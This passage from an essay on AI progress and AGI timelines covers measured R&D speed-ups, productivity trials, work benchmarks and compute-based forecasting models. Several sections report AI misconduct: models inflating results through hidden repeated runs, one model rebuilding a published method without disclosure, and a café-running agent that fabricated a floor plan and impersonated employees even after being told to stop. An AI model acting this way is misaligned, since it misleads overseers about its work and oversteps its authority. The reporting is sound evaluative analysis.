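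The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In a November 29 interview, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) makes clear that he meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, and that he did not claim the process runs without people.

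The two statements can both be true. If each improvement takes more work to find than the last, a laboratory needs more and more labor just to keep its index rising steadily. AI could supply that labor, and so be a major factor in progress, without speeding it up. It is also possible that the company learned something new in November, or that its chief was promoting a product.

The October finding is the better evidence because it concerns a measured rate. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with a faster launch schedule, but the pace of releases is a poor measure of progress. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18 that differed in how they traded speed against depth. A company can release such variants quickly without discovering much between releases.

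### What workers report and what trials find

Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher. According to Todd, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers in February was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. A few months later, the average estimate for Mythos was four times. By October, staff who voted with emoji in informal polls put the effect of the best internal model at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

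In Cotra's model, a twelvefold speed-up in labor would speed up overall progress by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6, or somewhat less once the easy discoveries have been made. That roughly agrees with METR's estimate. But people who use AI most are more likely to answer such polls, and an employee who finishes a twelve-hour job in an hour may never have thought the job worth twelve hours. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement and now try far more of them. The extra experiments are useful, but probably less so on average than the ones people already thought worth the time.

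Outside estimates have been lower. When staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true increase at a factor of about 1.6, enough to speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. METR (2026) also judged a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report to be weak evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. It says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

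A randomized trial can measure AI's effect without relying on what workers believe. Between February and June 2025, METR ran one with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them, which is a good reason to distrust later surveys.

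In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, and METR considers both results unreliable.

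The problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and him 20.

Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours and the other three to one hour, so the whole list takes 66 hours instead of 100, a saving of 34%. If he submits only the first seven to the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

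METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection worse. Some participants were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long each task had taken. METR could assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but the people who gain most from AI would be the least willing to join.

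METR believes AI was helping these programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its later trial probably understates the gain. The first trial remains good evidence about early 2025 tools in projects the programmers knew well, but it provides very little evidence about Anthropic's internal models in late 2026.

### Tests of AI doing research alone

AI could also speed up research by doing whole projects without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training technique. Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, as the standard for comparison. It chose two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It cut off their internet access, gave each 3,000 hours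 of computing on graphics chips, and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

Neither technique came close to SDPO, the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing technique. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out a part that broke the task's limits, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

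Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, though they acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the results. If a score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless technique will be about 1.5 points above its true average, which could be mistaken for a discovery. Sol did not mention its repeated runs in the write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Anyone using these models for research would have to check everything, which would use up some of the time that AI saves.

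Newer models did better but still did not match the published result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper during training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short. A lack of good ideas is therefore only part of the problem, since these models also had trouble carrying out an existing one.

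The test sets a demanding standard because it measures AI against SDPO, a published success, when many human research projects produce nothing. A capable human team with the same 3,000 hours might also have failed to match SDPO. SDPO is also only one technique in one area of research, so the 15% figure doesn't measure the share of AI research that AI can do.

Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result with more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the agents could build and run experiments before they could turn them into findings that an expert would accept.

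In August, METR (2026) found no appreciable acceleration yet in the public record of algorithmic optimization, the search for faster or more efficient algorithms. This is another reason to doubt that AI has sped up every kind of discovery. METR was somewhat puzzled by the result, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January that a simple model, run at trivial cost, beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried. AI companies had also announced many efficiency gains from their own tools. Companies may be keeping their best discoveries out of the public record.

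### How the results fit together

The measurements cover different periods and different kinds of work, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 19% slowdown comes from the first half of 2025, before agents could handle long tasks. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers the year to October 2026 and includes models that the public has never used.

In Epoch AI's test, AI worked without any human involvement. At Anthropic, people still choose the ideas, notice when a result is too good to be true and decide what to try next, while AI does much of the work in between. Models that fail to invent a technique alone can still save those people a great deal of time. Consistent with this, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

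The disagreement between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is harder to explain. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, or it may have started from an unusually slow period. The companies also use different indexes, and a change in benchmarks could account for part of the gap.

METR's assessment is the strongest evidence about the present pace of progress, because it measures the models themselves and draws on internal data. It is weaker evidence about what is causing that pace. A randomized trial would show this better, but there is no valid recent one, and none has tested the staff of a leading AI company. AI has probably made Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks noticeably faster, and a doubling is plausible. The evidence for a doubling across the industry is weak, and there is hardly any evidence about the pace of progress on messy work.

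Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report. Its estimate surprised even some people who had been watching for a speed-up. Greenblatt, who had taken the possibility seriously for years, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But a forecast depends even more on whether the speed-up will grow, and experts disagree about that. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop and describes two camps. Some people expect AI to take over the research entirely and capabilities to accelerate rapidly, while others regard AI as one more software tool.

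Even a constant speed-up from AI would matter if growth in compute slowed. Suppose algorithms and training compute each supplied half of past progress, and growth in compute then drops from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year. Without help from AI, overall progress falls to about 63% of its old pace. If AI has tripled the rate of algorithmic discovery, overall progress instead rises to about 1.6 times its old pace. But that rate of discovery would be difficult to sustain, because researchers would also have less new compute for their experiments.

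## What AI does in ordinary work and in the economy

The evidence of fast progress in the last two sections comes mostly from tasks where somebody has already decided what to do, defined success and gathered the necessary files. At work, people often have to find out what the task is, get information from busy colleagues and live for months with the results of a bad decision. Watching AI do real work, or close imitations of it, shows how well it handles these conditions. Sales and productivity figures show whether customers find it worth paying for and how much it has changed the economy.

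### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval test consists of well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions, designed by people with at least 14 years' experience. When it appeared in September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, Wiblin reports, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI models, which may favor AI answers more than people would, but less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the human answers.

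Fable 5 did far worse on AA-Briefcase, a test that imitates a month of work in fields such as product management. It had to sort through thousands of disorganized files and balance people's conflicting demands. It scored higher than the other models but met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. This figure may understate its ability. If a task has 30 independent requirements, a model that meets each one 89% of the time will meet all of them in only 3% of attempts. But an employer would still need someone who knows the job well enough to find the three or so requirements it missed.

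Epoch AI tried to automate 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models received about the same background as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

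The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty results as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style. Hong tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and they also fell short of the employee standard.

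Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate it. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score will stay low even as they improve, so a flat score in later rounds would not mean that progress had stopped.

Models also tend to answer the question they are given but miss related problems they should raise. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by a company that sells training data, describes a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale was delayed past the end of August 2027, which a good accountant would have pointed out.

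The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. A project counts as automated if reviewers think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In early results quoted in a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. In 45.6% of the failures the work was below professional standard, and in 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed. The results predate December 2025, when programmers began to rely on agents, so they are a baseline rather than a measure of current models.

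### Code that a maintainer would accept

AI is best at programming, but even there many solutions that pass a test are not good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The changes came from agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit, because the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

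*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, grades code against the maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning work on their own projects into test problems. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover correctness, design and thoroughness. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of a program that also exists in a similar part, and a thorough agent should fix both. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Other solutions receive a weighted score, so a result of 45% does not mean that maintainers would accept 45% of the changes.

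The model solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. The tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria than those in version 1.0.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
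| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5 lost 9 points on the harder version and Gemini 4 Argon lost 21. The two are only three points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so models that score about the same across many benchmarks can differ greatly on larger and less fully specified work. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Outsiders cannot yet judge the benchmark well. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the previous version, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

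### Running a shop

In some trials, AI runs a whole business. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can. Wiblin reports that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. At that rate, models would reach the human figure in about nine months. However, the simulation rewards some odd strategies, such as talking suppliers into almost giving their stock away. Some newer models have earned less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

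The AI Village gives models projects in the real world. The models raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and organized an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Earlier models lost track of their tasks and needed people to step in. Models from mid-2026 kept working, but spent too much of their time planning rather than carrying out their plans.

Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. In two months the café sold about $10,400 of coffee and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Mona made up a floor plan for the outdoor seating application. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol license, and when told to stop, it tried again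 under another employee's name. It ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The San Francisco shop's funds fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Its agent handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning.

It is hard to say how badly these agents did, because most new cafés fail and nobody ran a similar shop next door with a human manager for comparison. Two years earlier, an agent that could keep a café open at all would have been surprising. Still, a sensible employer would fire a manager who impersonated colleagues. These results also predate the strongest models of autumn 2026.

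### Revenue, adoption and productivity

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Wiblin thinks revenue on this scale refutes the claim that AI is useless, since people rarely spend tens of billions of dollars on something that doesn't help them. Anthropic was charging perhaps twice what it cost to answer each prompt, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

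These figures are a poor basis for extrapolation. In the first months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing at a rate that would have multiplied it by 85 in a year. Wiblin noted that, at that rate, the company's revenue would equal world output in early 2028. Quarterly growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would not equal world output until 2031, so one quarter's results moved the projected date by three years.

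The gains are hard to find outside the biggest technology firms. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. It found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had stayed flat at 493 large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. AI may still have helped these companies work more efficiently. If every accounting firm uses AI to work faster and competition forces them to cut their prices, their customers gain while margins and revenue per worker stay the same.

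National productivity statistics should capture more of that gain because they adjust for falling prices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so the national figure shows no sign of an AI boom.

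One reason is that many people use AI but few use it for much of their work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey's researchers put the resulting productivity gain at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that each assisted hour became 25% more productive. At that rate, AI's share of all working hours would have to rise by four percentage points in a year to add one point to that year's growth. Usage has grown since 2024, but a company may hold back even when a model is good enough. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a new record for autonomous work will not by itself persuade large companies to give AI control.

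### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call such technologies "normal", however important they are. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. Faster invention does not speed up the other two much, because companies have to change their habits, rules and training. High-stakes uses spread even more slowly. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

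Their main historical comparison is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings, but this required new factories and differently trained staff. A company that gives its employees a chatbot and changes nothing else may be in the same position as those first owners.

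The slow part of electrification was reorganizing factories, not delivering motors, so the faster spread of software does not by itself answer this comparison. A better reply from critics is that a capable AI could do some of the reorganizing. Unlike a motor, an agent can study how a company works, write the software that connects its systems and train the staff. Mona's dealings with Swedish officials are a small example, though its invented floor plan shows that agents are still far from doing this work reliably. Even with a flawless agent, some delays would remain, because licensing offices, courts and customers move at their own pace.

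Sarma and colleagues treat the dispute over the speed of AI adoption as separate from the one over whether current designs can reach AGI, so someone can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about adoption and still expect AGI soon.

### What economic figures reveal about AGI

Weak economic effects are therefore poor evidence that AGI is distant. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Because adoption is slow, she thinks the chance of weak productivity figures in 2026 is 80% if AGI will arrive by 2030 and 95% if it won't. Weak figures should then lower her estimate only from 50% to 46%.

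AI can also improve a great deal before it saves anyone time. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and she has to do the whole task herself if the attempt is bad. If the AI succeeds 10% of the time, she still spends ten hours on average. At 50% she spends six hours, and at 90% she spends two. Hong and colleagues expect much larger economic effects as AI reaches the required standard on more tasks.

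Even a large change in one occupation can be hard to detect in national statistics. If programmers earn 2% of all pay and AI doubles what each one produces, total output rises by only about 2%. Spread over two years, that adds about one percentage point a year to growth, which ordinary fluctuations could hide.

The economy would be better evidence if a product that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI had been on sale for several years, because weak economic effects would then suggest that the tests had missed something important. No such product exists yet. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer, which he notes are just one part of most jobs.

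High revenue is also poor evidence that AGI is near, because a narrow product can earn a great deal. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. They left industries such as government and real estate out of their benchmark for this reason. A company could become very profitable by selling AI for programming, finance and law even if its models could not do most other jobs.

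Revenue alone doesn't show how much work AI is doing, because it also depends on the price of that work. Wiblin estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annual revenue of over $200 billion by the end of 2026. People worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year. If AI cost as much as the people it replaced, $200 billion would pay for 0.4% of the world's work. If it cost 3% as much, as it did on METR's software tasks, $200 billion would pay for about 13%. A company that kept AGI to itself for research might earn nothing from it.

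Revenue matters to timelines mainly because it funds scaling, so a slowdown in sales could delay AGI even if it provided no new evidence about what the models can do.

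## Models that turn trends into dates

Compute may grow more slowly after 2029, delaying AGI, while AI speeds up progress by doing more of the research. Quantitative models combine several such trends to estimate when AGI will arrive. Their estimates depend heavily on guesses, but anyone can change a guess and see how far the date moves.

### Compute anchors

The earliest models of this kind estimated when a computer would perform as many operations per second as a human brain. Hans Moravec used this approach in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

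*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called "Biological Anchors", instead estimates how much compute it would take to *train* something like a brain. It forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The simplest anchor estimates the computation needed to train AGI by counting the operations a human brain performs while growing up. Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI notes in its guide to the forecast that Google's PaLM model had already used 2.5 × 10²⁴ by 2022. The largest models of 2026 use around 1.3 × 10²⁷, more than a thousand times the anchor, and none is AGI. If Cotra's figure for the brain is roughly right,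 current designs therefore learn much less from each operation than a child does.

Cotra doubted that 10²⁴ operations would be enough. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as what a face looks like. She "somewhat arbitrarily" raised the estimate by a factor of about 1,000 but still gave this anchor little weight. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some rich company would probably have built transformative AI already.

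Her other anchors are much larger:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person growing up | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network; 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per data point | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
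| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The neural network anchors estimate training compute by multiplying the operations the network performs per second of experience by the seconds of experience in each data point and the number of data points. Cotra's central estimates were 10¹⁶ operations a second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If such a network needed one data point per parameter, and each data point contained 30 seconds of experience, training would take 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² operations.

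The length of a data point is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for running a company. It differs from METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks a finished model can do. Cotra called the length of a data point her biggest source of uncertainty, and using the long version instead of the short one changes the estimate by a factor of 100,000.

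For the evolution anchor, she estimated that our ancestors since the first neurons were, on average, about as complex as a nematode worm. A nematode's nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ operations a second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra then estimated when a company could afford each amount. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy. These assumptions led to about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2050.

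In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short data points might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected.

### What Biological Anchors got wrong

Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress, although most of the criticism was about the anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her 2020 assumptions with later measurements, using a review by John Crox. She assumed that effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but algorithms improved about threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold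 or so she had assumed.

A ten-billion-fold increase takes 18 years at a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, but less than ten at 10.7-fold. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, then lowered it. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main component of her model.

Her anchors give much earlier dates with the corrected rate. After six years of threefold annual improvement, a 2026 training run is equivalent to a 2020 run with about 700 times as much compute, or nearly 10³⁰ operations. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would pass the short-horizon median in about two years, the medium-horizon median in four and a half, and the evolution anchor in 11. The limits on chips and money would slow that growth, so the later dates are too early, but even the evolution anchor no longer looks unreachable.

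Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that the method was flawed because some new approach would make the calculation irrelevant. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, no such break has happened, and the reasoning models of 2024 were too small a change to count. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that a model that looked complicated could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. He was right about this weakness, but he focused on Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, and only briefly mentioned algorithmic progress, which he should have stressed instead.

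Marius Hobbhahn pointed out a related problem in 2022. Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve. This made her forecast look more certain than it should have and give too little probability to early dates.

Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", from 2023, bases its estimate on the scaling law for pretraining instead of the brain. In its thought experiment, a perfect judge reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The average evidence the judge gains from each token equals the model's error minus the lowest possible error. For Chinchilla that difference is about 0.16, so the judge needs about 29 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1 (ln 100 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 29). A model that could fool the judge for 10,000 tokens could presumably write a research paper as a person would. With the 2024 constants, such a model would need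 about 10³⁸ operations.

A human judge would miss much of the evidence. If she needed 50 times as much text as a perfect judge, the requirement would fall to about 3 × 10²⁸, so one guess about the judge changes the answer more than a billionfold. The method is also better at giving an upper limit than a date, since an AI could do excellent research without writing like a person.

### Research feedback

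Tom Davidson added research feedback to Cotra's framework in 2023. His model divides research on software and chips into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of these tasks, which speeds up research and raises effective compute further. An important input is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them.

A simplified version of the software half needs three equations:

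- Effective compute = C × S, where C is physical compute and S is the efficiency of the software.
- Research output: R = (labor)^α × (compute for experiments)^ζ.
- Growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β.

The exponent α measures how much extra labor helps, and ζ does the same for compute. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

Suppose AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI workers, so labor grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(α − β). As software improves, that rate rises if α is larger than β and falls if β is larger, even though AI does all the research.

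Small differences in how long each doubling of research speed takes relative to the last have large effects on a forecast. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months when each takes 70% as long as the one before, but 13 years when each takes 20% longer. The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* used roughly the first ratio, and the median case of its successor uses the second.

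More chips can keep progress going after it would otherwise have faded. Progress can stall if there are too few chips for experiments or if it depends on work that AI cannot yet do.

Davidson's model originally put AGI in 2040, according to the AI Futures Project, or 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. With Crox's corrected growth rates, it gives 2030. Research feedback was barely measurable when Davidson built the model, so this shift of ten years or more comes almost entirely from faster compute growth and better algorithms.

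### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, estimates how much effective compute AGI needs from the abilities of existing AI, without using the brain. It has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This ends with the Automated Coder, when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The original version extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches a length that the forecaster thinks is enough. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, and for AI's own contribution to research.
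2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. The company no longer needs people for AI research.
3. **AI improving itself.** The main milestone for general ability is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI.

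The model has 33 parameters. Forecasters choose a range of values for each. A program then draws one value from each range and calculates a possible future. The program repeats this many times to produce a spread of dates. In the December version, with Eli Lifland's settings, research taste alone produced ever-faster doublings in 38% of the simulations. In the rest, the feedback faded unless something else, such as more compute, kept it going.

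Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo both adjusted the model's results to make their own forecasts. In December, Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2085. Kokotajlo kept the median from his own settings but widened the range around it.

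### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR found the larger model too complex and built one with eight parameters, which took him about 15 hours. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, two equations do most of the work:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln H))

S′ is the rate at which software efficiency rises, L is human labor, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so automating half the tasks doubles the effective labor on those that remain. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and v sets how quickly automation increases with ability.

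Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, that software was becoming five times as efficient each year, and that compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. Together, these two trends increase effective compute 13-fold a year. At the middle of his ranges, AI needs about two million times more effective compute to go from 37.5% to 99% of tasks, which would take 5.7 years, until late 2031. The full model also allows for AI speeding up software research and for compute growth slowing after 2029. These effects largely offset each other, and the median date is 2032.

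In the simple calculation, the same increase takes three years at the fast end of Kwa's range for v and more than eight at the slow end. The other important source of uncertainty is the parameter β, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Most of the growth in Kwa's forecast comes from compute and from software progress that was already under way, and little comes from faster research. Kwa gives labor a small exponent, around 0.2 in the middle of his ranges, so automating 99% of tasks multiplies effective labor by 100 but research output by only about 2.6 if compute is unchanged. In Cotra's 2026 model, where the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, the same increase in labor would make discoveries come ten times as fast.

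Kwa's model is conservative in some ways. AI never does every task, and extra work on the tasks it does well cannot make up for the tasks it does badly. But Kwa describes most of the parameter values as educated guesses, and he cannot test the model properly on the past because AI automated very little research before 2025. He thinks any reasonable forecasting model will give a date before 2036 for superhuman AI researchers, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it, but this claim is about models with assumptions similar to his. Progress could hit a wall if AI lacks a method of learning on the job, for example, and none of the model's eight parameters represents that.

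### One parameter and 21 years

Kwa's strongest objection to the larger model was that changing a single parameter could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less progress than the one before.

Suppose the horizon has to double 12 times and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes the same time, the wait is four years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it is 2.4 years, and if each takes 10% more, it is 7.1 years. The first four doublings would take 16, 14 and 19 months respectively, which are too close to tell apart with a few noisy measurements.

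The AI Futures Project prefers a model in which each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, because an exponential trend never reaches the infinite horizon that AGI implies. A physicist commenting on the project's post objected that a finite horizon would be enough. A programmer's whole career contains perhaps ten years of actual programming, the physicist argued, so an AI that is reliable at ten-year tasks would already be superhuman.

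Kokotajlo replied by describing a graph of how much a person and an AI each achieve against the time they spend on a task. The AI starts ahead but gains more slowly, so the person eventually overtakes it. The AI's horizon is the task length at which that happens. If AI improves until it gains as quickly as the person, the lines never cross and the horizon becomes infinite. He also accepted the physicist's alternative of keeping the exponential and choosing a lower threshold.

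The threshold is nearly as uncertain as the curve. In early 2026 Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder needed an 80% horizon of three years, while Lifland thought it needed about 125 years, a difference of 5.4 doublings. Kokotajlo calculated that switching to an ordinary exponential, with his other settings unchanged, would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With a recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential gave 2030 instead.

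### From *AI 2027* to the August update

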